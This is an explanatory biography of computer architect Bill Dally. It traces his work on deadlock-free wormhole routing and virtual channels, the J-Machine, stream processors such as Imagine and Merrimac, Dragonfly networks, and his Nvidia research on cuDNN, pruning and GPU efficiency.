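# Bill Dally: his career at Caltech, MIT, Stanford and Nvidia

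## Who is Bill Dally, and what did he work on at Caltech and MIT?

William J. (Bill) Dally, born in 1960, is an American computer architect. Since January 2009 he has been chief scientist of Nvidia, the company whose chips run much of the world's AI. Computer engineers knew him long before that for his work on how the processors of a large machine pass messages to one another. In 2025 he shared the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and four others, for contributions to modern machine learning.

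Nearly all of his work concerns parallel computers, in which many processors work on one problem at the same time. A node is a processor together with its own memory and its connection to the others. The links and routers that carry messages between nodes make up the interconnection network, and the wiring pattern is its topology. Nodes may form a ring, for example, or a mesh (a grid in which each node connects to its nearest neighbours), or a torus (a mesh whose edges wrap around, so that the last node in a row connects to the first). A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia became known for making GPUs, which are now the main hardware for AI.

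As a graduate student, Dally began working on how to move data between the processors in such a machine fast enough to keep them busy. This is much harder than adding processors, which is fairly easy.

Dally's father was a professor of mechanical engineering. In *Alumnus Profile*, an interview for the Caltech publication ENGenuity, Dally recalled first programming a computer in junior high school, through a teletype, and later talking someone into hiring him to program microcomputers although he had no training. He earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Virginia Tech, then joined Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, where he helped design the Bellmac 32, an early 32-bit microprocessor. While working there, he earned a master's degree from Stanford in 1981.

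### Caltech, 1983 to 1986

Dally's adviser at Caltech was Charles (Chuck) Seitz, whose group had built the Cosmic Cube, a 64-node parallel computer that worked by passing messages. Dally designed the MOSSIM Simulation Engine and the torus routing chip there, according to the QEPrize's official biography, *Dr Bill Dally*. The MOSSIM Simulation Engine was a special-purpose machine for testing chip designs before they were manufactured. It treated each transistor as a switch that is either open or closed. The torus routing chip came out of his doctoral thesis.

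The thesis, *A VLSI Architecture for Concurrent Data Structures* (1986), starts from the complaints that computers are too slow and too hard to program. (VLSI, or very large scale integration, means putting very many transistors on one chip.) Dally proposed hiding the difficulty of parallel programming inside the data structures that programs already use. When an ordered list is stored as a tree, for example, every search begins at the root, so the root becomes a bottleneck however many processors the machine has. Dally's "balanced cube" spread the list over all the nodes and let a search begin at any of them. On N nodes, a search took time proportional to log N, and the number of searches that could run at once grew as N/log N. The thesis won Caltech's Clauser prize for the most original PhD thesis of 1986, according to the catalogue note on the book version.

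The hardware chapter is the one people remember, though. Searches like these send a great many short messages, so the network limits the machine's performance.

### Wormhole routing

In store-and-forward routing, the older way to move a message across several nodes, each node on the route received the whole message before sending it on. In wormhole routing, a router reads the destination from the first small piece of the message, chooses the outgoing link and begins forwarding immediately. The remaining pieces follow, so a long message stretches across several links at once.

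Suppose a message makes 10 hops, each router takes 20 nanoseconds (ns), and transmitting the whole message over one link takes 1,000 ns. Storing the whole message at each stop takes 10 × (20 + 1,000) = 10,200 ns. Wormhole routing takes 10 × 20 + 1,000 = 1,200 ns, because the message's length adds to the delay only once. If the distance doubles to 20 hops, the times become 20,400 ns and 1,400 ns. Dally wrote in the thesis that the first delay depends on the product of length and distance, and the second on their sum.

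Who invented wormhole routing is less clear than most short accounts suggest. *On the benefit of supporting virtual channels in wormhole routers* credits Dally and Seitz with introducing it, and the prize biography describes the torus routing chip as pioneering it. But Dally's thesis cites earlier work for wormhole routing, and Seitz had described it by 1984. In the list of original results at the front of the thesis, Dally instead claimed virtual channels, which make wormhole routing safe.

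### Deadlock and virtual channels

Wormhole routing needs that safety because a blocked message stays in the network. When its first piece cannot advance, the pieces behind it stop too, and they block every other message that needs the links they occupy. The worst case is deadlock, in which messages wait for each other in a circle and none can move.

Four nodes, numbered 0 to 3, could be connected in a ring by one-way links, each with its own queue. If every queue is full of messages for the node on the opposite side of the ring, no message can ever move. Each message needs room in the next queue, which cannot empty until the queue after it does, and so on around the ring.

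Dally and Seitz found an exact test for whether a routing scheme can deadlock. It uses a channel dependency graph, which has a dot for every channel (a one-way link with its queue) and an arrow from one channel to another whenever the routing scheme could send some message directly from the first to the second. A fixed routing scheme is free of deadlock if and only if this graph has no cycle. "Fixed" means that the route depends on the message's destination and never on other traffic. The theorem also assumes that every node eventually takes in the messages addressed to it. Dally proved the theorem in his thesis, and he and Seitz published it in 1987 in *Deadlock-free message routing in multiprocessor interconnection networks*.

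The proof starts with a network that has a cycle. Filling every queue along the cycle with messages bound two channels ahead, as in the ring above, locks the network. If there is no cycle, one can number the channels so that every message moves from higher numbers to lower ones. The lowest-numbered channel with a full queue then feeds only channels whose queues are not full, so its messages can advance and the network cannot be in deadlock.

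A ring contains a cycle, so it seems to fail this test. Dally's solution was to give each physical link two separate queues, called virtual channels, which take turns using the same wires. In the four-node ring, one set of channels is labeled "high" and the other "low". A message starts on the high channels and switches to the low ones after it has passed node 0. This turns the circle of dependencies into a spiral with two turns, and because messages only move inward along it, there is no cycle. The design needs extra queue space on the chip and some control logic, but both queues share the long wires between nodes, which are the expensive part.

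Ebrahimi and Daneshtalab observed in *EbDa* that many later designs build on Dally's theory, but that finding a graph without cycles gets very difficult as the number of channels grows. Ruling out all cycles is also stricter than necessary for adaptive routing, in which routers may steer messages around congestion. José Duato showed in the 1990s that cycles are then harmless if a blocked message can always fall back on a set of escape channels that is itself free of deadlock. In *Deadlock-free adaptive routing in multicomputer networks using virtual channels*, Dally and Aoki (1993) similarly described one scheme that permits cycles among channels and rules them out only among the packets actually waiting for each other.

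The torus routing chip implemented the theory in silicon. It had about 10,000 transistors and two virtual channels on each link between nodes, and it could serve a two-dimensional torus of up to 65,536 nodes. Dally began the design in August 1985 and sent it for manufacture in September. The first batch, in early December, failed because of fabrication errors. A second run of the same design arrived a week later with some fully working chips, which showed that the scheme worked in hardware. The chips were not fast, with a measured delay of 150 ns, but Dally estimated that a redesign could cut this to 50 ns.

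### The case for few dimensions

The thesis also contains an argument about network topology that Dally published as a journal article in 1990. Many parallel computers of the time connected their nodes in a binary cube. With 256 nodes, the cube has eight dimensions and each node has eight neighbours. Analysts usually favoured this network because messages make few hops in it, but they assumed that channels could be equally wide in any topology.

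Dally objected that wires are what cost money and space. A cube of many dimensions has to fit onto flat chips and boards, where it needs a great many long wires. So he fixed the number of wires crossing the middle of the machine and asked which network delivers a message soonest. The delay is

$$T = T_c\left(D + \frac{L}{W}\right)$$

where $T_c$ is the time for one step across a channel, $D$ the average number of channels on the route, $L$ the length of the message in bits and $W$ the width of a channel in bits.

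With 256 nodes, the binary cube has an average distance of 4, but its channels can be only one bit wide, so a 150-bit message takes 4 + 150 = 154 steps. A 16-by-16 torus has an average distance of 15, but its channels can be eight bits wide, so the same message takes 15 + 19 = 34 steps.

If every step takes the same time, the best number of dimensions rises slowly with the size of the network, from four for 4,096 nodes to five for about a million. If the delay of a wire grows in proportion to its length, two dimensions are always best. Dally acknowledged that a two-dimensional network of a million nodes would need 2,048 pins on each node, which nobody could build. The result depends on which resource is scarce, and when router chips later gained far more bandwidth, Dally argued for high-radix networks, whose routers have many ports.

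### The J-Machine

Dally was on the MIT faculty from 1986 to 1997. His first big project there followed directly from a calculation in his thesis. A conventional processor ran about 100 instructions to interpret an incoming message before it could start on the task. The tasks he had in mind averaged only 10 instructions, so a fast network would be of little use with such a processor.

His answer was the J-Machine, built from message-driven processors that his group designed with Intel. Each was a chip of about 1.1 million transistors that combined a processor, memory and a router. When a message arrived, the hardware itself stored it and started the corresponding task. *The Message Driven Processor* (Dally, Ahmed and colleagues, 1991) dates the first chips to 27 June 1991 and the first running program to 16 July.

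*The J-machine multicomputer* (Dally, Wallach and Noakes, 1993) reported a working machine of 512 nodes. By July 1994, MIT's machine had 1,024 nodes, and Caltech and Argonne National Laboratory each had a 512-node machine, according to MIT News' *J-machine foreshadows new direction in computers*. The "J" stood for jellybean, because the chips were meant to be cheap and plentiful. Each node had one megabyte of main memory, when ordinary desktop computers often had 16. Dally reasoned that because the processor had fallen from half the cost of a computer in 1967 to under one percent, a designer could add many more processors for little extra money and solve the same problem faster.

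Dally told MIT News that sending a four-word message took three instructions, compared with 600 on Intel's fastest parallel computer. Dally and colleagues gave the time in the network as 60 ns per hop plus 120 ns per word, which is about 1.1 microseconds for a four-word message over ten hops. Richard Lethin, one of the graduate students who designed the chip, said a message took 1.5 microseconds on average, compared with 1,000 or more between office computers on an Ethernet network.

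Dally has called the J-Machine the project he is proudest of. In the ENGenuity interview, he remembered its network as a three-dimensional torus, but the 1991 presentation describes a three-dimensional mesh, and MIT News likewise described nodes linked to their neighbours on the same board and on the boards above and below. The papers are the better evidence. The J-Machine sent every message first along X, then Y, then Z. Because a mesh, unlike a torus, has no wrap-around links, this order leaves no cycle in the dependency graph, so the network needs no virtual channels to prevent deadlock.

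Biographies of Dally often credit the J-Machine with separating mechanism from programming model. A programming model is how a programmer pictures the machine. In one model, programs send each other messages; in another, they all read and write a shared memory; in dataflow, each operation runs as soon as its inputs arrive. Researchers had tended to build a different machine for each model. Dally wanted hardware with a few basic mechanisms (for communication, synchronisation and naming data across the machine) that software could use to implement any of these models.

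Spertus and Dally (1991), in *Experiments with Dataflow on a General-Purpose Parallel Computer*, tried this with dataflow, for which other groups had built special computers. The J-Machine had a tag meaning "empty" that was not designed specifically for dataflow. When the two inputs to an addition arrive in separate messages, the first message triggers the addition, which fails because the place for the other input holds this tag. The failure starts a small routine that stores the first value and stops. When the second message arrives, the first value is already stored, so the addition succeeds.

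The dataflow system worked, but it took 431 steps to compute the factorial of 4, compared with 315 in Concurrent Smalltalk, the language Dally had developed in his thesis. The test showed that dataflow could run on general hardware, but it is little evidence of speed on real problems, because the program was tiny and the simulator counted every instruction as equally long. Spertus and Dally also built a second version that grouped several operations together to cut the overhead.

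Industry was slower to adopt the idea of many small nodes. Dally told MIT News in 1994 that the idea had been difficult to export because it was such a big change from how companies worked. Lethin added that the machine was hard to program, since someone had to keep a thousand nodes from interfering with each other.

### The M-Machine and Cray

The next MIT machine applied the same economic reasoning within a chip. Fillo, Keckler and colleagues (1995) calculated in *The M-Machine Multicomputer* that by 1993 a 64-bit processor filled only 11 percent of a large chip. They proposed using more of the area for arithmetic units and keeping those units busy by letting several threads (separate sequences of instructions) share them. Each chip held up to six threads, and on every cycle the hardware chose instructions from those whose data were ready. A thread waiting for memory used only the space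 that held its state. The design had 12 arithmetic and memory units per node in 1995 and nine in the journal article by Fillo and colleagues (1997).

Guarded pointers let threads from different programs share the chip safely. These are memory addresses that carry their own access rights, so a program can reach only the data it holds a valid pointer to. Fillo and colleagues projected from the design that a 32-node machine would have 128 times the peak performance of a 1996 single-processor computer with as much memory, for 1.5 times the chip area, though real programs seldom get near peak performance. Stephen Keckler, Dally's doctoral student, later followed him to Nvidia.

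Dally also worked with the supercomputer maker Cray Research from 1989, and by his own account he collaborated on the design of its T3D and T3E parallel computers. There is some independent support for this. MIT News reported in 1994 that Cray was developing a product based on the J-Machine research, but it did not name the product, and the T3D had already started shipping in late 1993. Scott and Thorson of Cray Research described the T3E's network as a three-dimensional torus with adaptive routing and carefully assigned virtual channels, so ideas that Dally had worked on since Caltech did end up in a commercial supercomputer. The evidence for how much of the design was his own is mainly his word.

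## What did he do at Stanford as researcher, author and department chair?

At MIT, Dally had worked on reducing the overhead of messages between processors. After moving to Stanford in 1997, he took up much the same problem inside a single chip, where fetching data takes more time and energy than calculating with it.

Dally, Hanrahan and colleagues (2003) quantified this for the chips of the time in *Merrimac*. One 64-bit arithmetic operation took about 50 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Bringing in its three operands over wires about 15 millimetres long, roughly the width of the chip, took about 1,000 picojoules, or 20 times as much. Over wires a hundredth as long, it took only 10 picojoules. More than 200 arithmetic units would fit on a chip costing under $100, but ordinary processors could not supply data to nearly that many. Kapasi, Rixner and colleagues (2003) noted in *Programmable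 Stream Processors* that arithmetic units and their registers took up only 6.5 percent of the area of Intel's Itanium 2.

### Stream processing and the Imagine chip

Stream processing requires the programmer to specify where data will go next. A stream is a sequence of records of the same type. A kernel is a small routine that performs the same calculation on every record in its input streams and writes the results to output streams. A kernel cannot access any other data in memory.

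In a video encoder, for example, the first stream might hold squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A kernel splits each square into four blocks of brightness values and two of colour values, which takes 6,464 operations in one version. The next kernel compresses those blocks. Because the programmer specifies in the code that the second kernel uses the first one's output, the compiler can keep the blocks on the chip between the two steps.

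Dally's group built a chip called Imagine around this idea. It had three levels of storage, for which Ahn, Dally and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluating the Imagine Stream Architecture*, gave these figures at a clock speed of 200 MHz:

| Storage | What it holds | Size | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local registers | Temporary values inside a kernel | 9.7 kilobytes | 217.6 GB/s |
| Stream register file | Streams passing between kernels | 128 kilobytes | 12.8 GB/s |
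| Off-chip memory | Original input and data needed later | 256 megabytes | 1.6 GB/s |

A conventional processor uses a cache, with circuits that select which data to keep nearby while a program runs. The Imagine processor needed no such circuits for its streams because the compiler made this selection in advance. When Imagine encoded video, 98.7 percent of data accesses went to the local registers and 0.21 percent went off the chip, according to Kapasi and colleagues.

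The Imagine chip had 48 arithmetic units in eight clusters of six. The clusters followed the same instructions, each working on a different record. While they ran one kernel, the chip could load the streams for the next, so the units rarely waited for memory.

On a test designed to push the arithmetic units to their limit, the chip reached 7.96 billion floating-point operations per second (gigaflops), out of a theoretical maximum of 8.13. On four real applications, Ahn and colleagues measured between 16 and 60 percent of peak, at 5.9 to 7.5 watts. The chip encoded 138 small video frames per second, several times faster than real time. The worst result came from 3D rendering, where stream lengths were hard to predict and Imagine often had to wait for a separate host processor to read one result and choose the next step.

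These speeds were about 40 percent of the forecast. In *Imagine*, Khailany, Dally and colleagues (2001) had expected a peak of 20 gigaflops and 18.3 billion operations per second on video encoding, but the measured figures were 7.96 and 7.36. Most of the gap seems to be due to clock speed, since a 20-gigaflops peak would have needed about 500 MHz. The architecture itself performed roughly as its designers had predicted.

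Two other research groups had reported poor performance from stream processors. Ahn and colleagues replied that those tests ran one kernel at a time, reading its input from memory and writing its output back, which loses the benefit of passing data between kernels. That is a fair reply for programs that chain many kernels, but not for programs without such a chain. Imagine's designers also chose the four applications themselves.

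Imagine used a measured 862 picojoules per floating-point operation at its peak. Ahn and colleagues calculated that a newer manufacturing process would cut this to 277, compared with 889 for a Texas Instruments signal processor and 3,600 for Intel's Pentium M. This comparison uses a scaled estimate for Imagine and the manufacturers' published peak figures for the other two chips.

### Merrimac

Dally led Merrimac, a plan to use stream processing for scientific computing, working with Pat Hanrahan, a Stanford professor of computer graphics. Each chip would have 64 units that multiply and add in one step, for a peak of 128 gigaflops. A machine with 8,192 of these chips would reach one petaflops, or a million billion operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time had a peak of about 0.04 petaflops. Dally and his colleagues estimated that the parts would cost $718 per node, with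 memory the largest expense.

Merrimac appears never to have got beyond design and simulation. Stanford University (2004) described the group as working on the architecture and first applications, and the published performance results come from a simulated node. That node sustained 11.4 to 33.5 gigaflops on three scientific applications, or 18 to 52 percent of its peak according to Dally and colleagues. Those percentages imply a simulated peak of about 64 gigaflops, half the peak planned for the chip.

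Simulation is reasonable evidence for a single processor of this kind, because Imagine's real running times had been within 6 percent of its simulator's, though always longer. No one tested the predicted cost and behaviour of a machine with thousands of nodes in this way.

### Did this work become the G80 and CUDA?

Dally told ENGenuity that the stream project "nicely morphed into" Nvidia's work on the G80 and CUDA. The G80 was the GPU in the GeForce 8800 graphics card, launched in November 2006. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming GPUs to do general calculations.

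The best evidence for this is the career of Ian Buck, a Stanford doctoral student and one of Merrimac's designers. Early GPU programmers had to express a scientific calculation as a drawing task. In Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview*, Buck recalled that moving an application to a GPU required a PhD in computer graphics. So he created Brook, a language based on streams, which ran on both GPUs and Merrimac. He then joined Nvidia to start CUDA, at first with one other engineer. Buck dated this to 2005, but Dally (2025), in *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation*, dated Buck's move to 2004. Buck also said that many of Merrimac's ideas influenced how GPUs could improve at general-purpose work.

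Dally had a direct connection too. He began consulting for Nvidia in 2003 on the NV50, the project that became the G80.

Nvidia's engineers gave a different reason for the chip's design. Older GPUs had one type of processor for the corners of the triangles in a scene and another for pixels. The corner processors sat mostly idle when triangles were large, and the pixel processors did when triangles were small. Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues (2008), in *NVIDIA Tesla*, explained that a single type of processor could switch between the two jobs, and that Microsoft's new graphics standard, DirectX 10, made it harder to choose a fixed ratio of one type to the other. They presented general computing as an opportunity created by this flexibility, although they developed the chip's computing features alongside CUDA.

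The dates also make it unlikely that the G80 began at Stanford. Its development took four years and $475 million, according to TechSpot's *History of the GPU*. The chip launched in November 2006, so work started around the end of 2002, before Dally became a consultant.

CUDA also dropped a central rule of stream processing, which in Imagine had limited each kernel to its own streams. Buck told Tom's Hardware that Brook had forced programmers to fit their algorithms to a limited pattern of memory access, while CUDA let them read and write memory however they wished. But CUDA programs still apply a kernel to many pieces of data at once, as stream programs did, and each of the G80's 16 multiprocessors had 16 kilobytes of fast memory that the program controlled, rather like Imagine's stream register file. Nvidia (2006) also called the chip's 128 arithmetic cores "stream processors", though the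 shared name is weak evidence that the design came from stream processing.

"Morphed into" therefore fairly describes CUDA's origins but is too strong for the G80 as a whole. The Computing Community Consortium, reporting on a talk by Dally, named Buck and Nvidia's John Nickolls as co-creators of CUDA, so the credit is shared even there. Dally and Hanrahan have since argued in *Communications of the ACM* that government-funded academic research led directly to GPU computing. Their case is strongest for the programming model, because one can trace a particular person and language from Stanford to Nvidia.

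### Routers with many ports

Merrimac's planned network used routers with 48 ports, far more than the low-dimensional networks Dally favoured in 1990 needed. By the time Merrimac was designed, router chips could move much more data, which changed the best network design.

A designer can divide a router's bandwidth among a few fast ports or many slow ones. With many ports, a message passes through fewer routers on its way, but takes longer to squeeze through each port. Kim, Dally, Towles and Gupta (2005), in *Microarchitecture of a High-Radix Router*, wrote the delay as

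$$T = 2t_r\log_k N + \frac{2kL}{B}$$

where $t_r$ is the delay of one router, $k$ its radix (number of ports), $N$ the number of nodes, $L$ the length of the message in bits and $B$ the router's total bandwidth in bits per second.

Suppose a network has 1,024 nodes, each router adds 20 nanoseconds (ns) and a message is 128 bits long. If each router handles 10 billion bits per second, the delay is about 302 ns with four ports per router and 899 ns with 32. At a trillion bits per second, it is 201 ns with four ports and 88 ns with 32. The higher bandwidth makes the time spent transmitting the bits tiny, so the delay depends almost entirely on the number of routers on the path.

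Kim and colleagues calculated that the best radix was about 40 with 2003 technology and would be about 127 by 2010. Routers with a radix that high are hard to build, because the number of possible connections between inputs and outputs grows with the square of the radix. The researchers proposed dividing the router's internal switch into smaller switches with queues between them. Dally also worked with Cray on the network of its BlackWidow supercomputer, which used 64-port routers.

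### Dragonfly

High-radix networks need long, expensive cables between cabinets. In *Technology-Driven, Highly-Scalable Dragonfly Topology*, Kim, Dally, Scott and Abts (2008) introduced a way to use fewer of them by making a group of neighbouring routers act like one router with far more ports.

A small Dragonfly can use routers with seven ports. Each router connects to two nodes, to the three other routers in its group and, by long cable, to two other groups. A group of four routers has eight nodes and eight long cables, enough to reach eight other groups directly. The network has nine groups and 72 nodes. A message to another group takes at most one short hop to the router with the right long cable, one hop over that cable and one more short hop. With 63 ports in use per router, the same pattern can connect 262,656 nodes.

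In a folded Clos network, the usual alternative, a message between distant cabinets goes up to a central switch over one long cable and down over another. Kim and colleagues estimated that for networks of 16,000 nodes or more, Dragonfly would cost 52 percent less than a folded Clos and 20 percent less than a flattened butterfly, an earlier high-radix design that Dally had helped develop.

The saving can cause congestion, because all eight nodes in one group of the small network have to share a single cable when they send messages to the same other group. The routers can relieve that cable by sending some messages through a third group, but each of those messages then uses two long cables. A Dragonfly's performance under heavy traffic therefore depends on how well its routers detect congestion, including on cables attached to other routers. Cray later used the topology in its XC supercomputers.

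### Companies and the department chair

Dally was also involved in four companies, with mixed results. In 1983, while at Caltech, he helped found Stac Electronics, which sold data-compression products. In 1994 a jury ordered Microsoft to pay Stac $120 million for infringing its patents. From 1997 he worked on Internet routers at Avici Systems, which went public in 2000 but later stopped making routers. He was chief technical officer of Velio Communications, which made chips for high-speed data links, from 1999 until LSI Logic bought it in 2003. In 2004 he took leave from Stanford to found Stream Processors, Inc., to commercialize stream processing. He was chief executive for the first year and then chairman. The company closed in 2009. In a VentureBeat interview that year, *Stanford’s Bill Dally leaps from academia to the computer graphics wars*, he said that a chip start-up needed about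 $50 million to reach profitability and that investors were unlikely to get the return they wanted.

He chaired Stanford's computer science department from 2005 until he joined Nvidia in January 2009, and for much of that time he was also chairman of Stream Processors. He told VentureBeat that he had been amazed at how few Stanford students went into computer science, given the demand for graduates. He remains an adjunct professor at Stanford.

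### Textbooks

Dally's three textbooks cover different levels of computer design. *Digital Systems Engineering* (1998), written with John Poulton, is for advanced students and working engineers. It covers the electrical problems that a diagram of logic gates doesn't show: supplying steady power, controlling noise, sending signals along real wires and synchronizing distant parts of a system.

Dally and Brian Towles, a member of the Imagine team, wrote *Principles and Practices of Interconnection Networks* (2004) for graduate students and network designers. It teaches how to choose a topology, route messages through it, allocate queues and links, and prevent deadlock. It also covers how routers work internally and how to measure a network's performance. The book brings together much of what Dally had worked on since his thesis.

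Dally wrote *Digital Design: A Systems Approach* (2012) with Curtis Harting for undergraduates taking a first course in the subject. It begins with simple logic and teaches students to describe circuits in Verilog, a hardware design language. It then shows them how to divide a large system into modules and specify how the modules fit together.

### Honours up to 2010

Most of Dally's academic honours recognise his work on networks and parallel machines. In 2000 he received the Maurice Wilkes Award, which the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives for an outstanding contribution by someone in roughly the first 20 years of a career. Both the ACM and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made him a fellow in 2002. He received the IEEE Computer Society's Seymour Cray Award in 2004 for his work on interconnection networks, parallel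 architectures and high-speed signalling, and in 2006 the society's Charles Babbage Award, given for contributions to parallel computation.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Dally in 2007, and the National Academy of Engineering did so in 2009, for contributions to the design of high-performance interconnection networks and parallel computer architectures. In 2010, by then at Nvidia, he won the Eckert–Mauchly Award, the leading prize in computer architecture, given jointly by the ACM and the IEEE. The award citation covered the same two subjects and did not mention stream processing.

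## What has he done as Nvidia's chief scientist?

Nvidia announced on 28 January 2009 that Dally would become its chief scientist and vice president of research, replacing David Kirk. In the Nvidia press release, chief executive Jensen Huang said that Dally's research on stream processing had greatly influenced the company's current work. Huang had talked him into leaving Stanford the year before. (Huang still runs Nvidia. The board reinstated him on 23 November 2026, after a period with an interim chief executive, according to Nvidia.)

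Dally was still Nvidia's chief scientist and senior vice president of research in August 2026, according to Applied Materials' profile *Bill Dally*. He described these as two jobs in a keynote at Nvidia's 2025 conference, reported in The Next Platform's *Nvidia Research* (2025). As chief scientist, he said, he looks into technology across the company and tries to improve it. He also runs Nvidia Research, which does the company's more speculative work.

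When Dally arrived, the research group had about a dozen people, working mainly on ray tracing (drawing scenes by simulating the paths of light), according to bdtechtube's *How a once-tiny research lab helped Nvidia become a $4 trillion-dollar company* (2025). It had roughly 175 researchers in 2019, more than 300 in 2023 and, according to Nvidia's *Innovation to Impact*, around 400 in March 2025. Applied Materials' profile gives "more than 300", which is probably an older figure.

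Before setting the group up in its present form, Dally looked at other companies' laboratories and found that most either published good research that their product teams ignored or did development work for those teams and little research, as he recalled in AIwire's *GTC 2019* (2019). He therefore brought product engineers in at the start of a project, so that researchers worked on real problems and the engineers felt some ownership of the result. He also preferred cheap experiments with a large payoff if they worked. Researchers and product teams began a joint project in 2013 that led to the ray-tracing circuits Nvidia put on sale in 2018.

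### cuDNN

In his 2025 keynote, Dally said machine learning was probably the most important thing his group ever handed to the product teams, The Next Platform reported. By his account, the work began at breakfast with Andrew Ng, a Stanford colleague who was then also at Google. Ng was using 16,000 CPUs (general-purpose processors) to train a neural network that found cats on the internet. Dally thought far fewer GPUs could do the job and assigned Bryan Catanzaro, a programming systems researcher, to work with Ng.

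Dally dated the breakfast to 2011 in that keynote. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a June talk in Singapore, he said he started the project in late 2010, and his 2025 slides also give 2010. Catanzaro recalled in *Working AI* that he worked at Nvidia Research after graduating from Berkeley in 2011. The idea may therefore date from 2010, but Catanzaro probably became involved later.

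Accounts also differ on the size of the improvement. Dally has said that 48 GPUs beat the 16,000 CPUs. But The Register (2013) reported that Google's system had 16,000 CPU *cores*, spread over 1,000 machines. Nvidia's *Accelerating AI with GPUs* compares 12 GPUs with 2,000 CPUs. The published result is the best guide. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) report in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* that they trained a network with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, also called weights) on three GPU machines in a couple of days. Each machine in their cluster had four GPUs, which would explain Nvidia's figure of 12.

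Catanzaro had meanwhile written a small library of neural-network routines for GPUs. When he showed the prototype to Nvidia's software team in early 2013, they panned it, according to Air Mail's *The Tech World's Oppenheimer*. Nvidia nevertheless turned it into a product, cuDNN, and released it in 2014.

The library spares researchers from writing and tuning code for a neural network's most demanding calculations, and from repeating that work for each new GPU. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) reported in *cuDNN* that adding the library to Caffe, a popular program for building neural networks, made a standard model 36 percent faster and reduced its memory use. Catanzaro co-wrote the paper. Dally did not, but he contributed by seeing the opportunity early and assigning someone to work on it.

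### Removing connections: Deep Compression and EIE

Dally kept a research group at Stanford, where his doctoral student Song Han worked on making neural networks smaller. They wanted to reduce the energy used to move data. For the manufacturing process they considered, they estimated that adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers took 0.9 picojoules (pJ), reading one from a small memory on the chip took 5 pJ, and reading one from external memory took 640 pJ. A network with a billion connections, run 20 times a second, would need 12.8 watts just to fetch its weights from external memory, which is too much for a phone.

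In *Deep Compression* (2015), Han, Mao and Dally shrank neural networks in three steps. The first was pruning, in which they trained a network normally, deleted every connection whose weight was close to zero, and retrained the rest to make up for the loss. Pruning removed about nine in ten connections from AlexNet, a well-known image classifier.

Next they sorted the remaining weights in each layer into clusters and gave every weight in a cluster the same value. The network then stores only a short label for each weight and a table of the shared values. Sixteen 32-bit weights, for example, take 512 bits. If they share four values, the table takes 128 bits and the sixteen two-bit labels take 32, or 160 in total. Further training adjusted the shared values. The last step, Huffman coding, gave the most common labels the shortest codes.

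AlexNet shrank from 240 megabytes to 6.9, a factor of 35, and the larger VGG-16 from 552 to 11.3, a factor of 49, with no loss of accuracy in either. The networks could now fit in on-chip memory, but individual layers ran only three to four times faster on ordinary processors because the remaining weights were scattered irregularly.

EIE was a processor design meant to capture the rest of the gain. It stored each surviving weight in four bits and its position in another four, and skipped a multiplication when either the weight or the input was zero. About 10 percent of weights and 30 percent of inputs were nonzero, so about 3 percent of the multiplications remained.

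In *EIE* (2016), Han, Liu and colleagues calculated a possible energy saving of 28,800 times by multiplying four factors: 120 for using on-chip memory, 10 for having fewer weights, 8 for storing them in fewer bits and 3 for skipping zero inputs. Their design was 13 times faster than a GPU running the uncompressed network and used 3,400 times less energy. It was 189 times faster than a CPU and used 24,000 times less energy.

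These figures come from simulation and a detailed chip layout, since the group did not manufacture EIE. They also apply to inputs processed one at a time, which is the worst case for a GPU. When the GPU processed 64 inputs together, it took 8.9 microseconds per input on one AlexNet layer, compared with 12.2 for EIE. EIE's speed advantage therefore held for tasks that can't wait for a batch, such as spotting a pedestrian from a moving car.

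*Retrospective* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges several limits of EIE's design. The position labels took as much space as the weights, each arithmetic unit needed a lot of supporting circuitry, and the scheme did not suit processors that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Large language models also have far too many weights for on-chip memory. However, many programs for running language models now store weights in four bits and calculate in 16, as EIE did.

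Dally spent four or five years after the first pruning paper looking for a version of pruning that would work in a GPU, and said in Singapore that he had published numerous papers on ideas that turned out to be bad. The version that worked forces the zeros into a pattern, allowing at most two nonzero weights in every group of four. The hardware stores those two weights with their positions, picks out the matching inputs and does an ordinary multiplication with no gaps. Nvidia's GPUs have supported this since the Ampere generation of 2020.

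### How one GPU became 5,000 times faster

This kind of sparsity is one of five factors in the account Dally gave in Singapore of 12 years of progress. He began with Kepler, Nvidia's GPU of 2012, which performed about four trillion operations per second (four teraflops), and ended with Blackwell, which is about 5,000 times faster at AI. He gave figures for four of the factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
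|---|---|
| Better manufacturing, from "28-nanometre" to "4-nanometre" chips | 3 |
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
| Sparsity | 2 |
| Two dies (pieces of silicon) sold as one GPU | 2 |
| Complex instructions (what remains) | about 13 |

The first four multiply to 384, and 5,000 divided by 384 is about 13. (The transcript has "six petaflops" for Maxwell, the generation after Kepler. This appears to be a slip for six teraflops, since it would otherwise mean a 1,500-fold jump in one generation.)

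Shorter formats save so much energy because a chip multiplies by combining every bit of one number with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication by hand. Two 32-bit numbers need 32 × 32 = 1,024 of these steps and two 16-bit numbers need 256, so halving the bits cuts the energy about fourfold. This agrees fairly well with the EIE paper's estimate that multiplying 16-bit whole numbers takes one-fifth as much energy as multiplying 32-bit ones. The energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its length.

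Dally's figure of 32 is a little puzzling, however, because he described the three halvings from 32 bits to 4 as gains of 4, 4 and "almost 4", which would multiply to nearly 64. If 64 were right, complex instructions would account for only a factor of 6 or 7.

His energy figures do support the larger number. A GPU uses about 30 pJ to fetch and decode one instruction and collect its inputs, but only 1.5 pJ to do a single multiply-add, so the arithmetic uses under 5 percent of the total. Nvidia responded by making each instruction do more. In the Volta generation of 2017, it added an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Nvidia calls the circuits that do this tensor cores. The arithmetic for this instruction uses 110 pJ and the overhead is still 30 pJ, so each multiply-add uses about 2.2 pJ in all,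 roughly one-fourteenth of the earlier 31.5 pJ. Neural networks can use such an instruction nearly all the time because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications.

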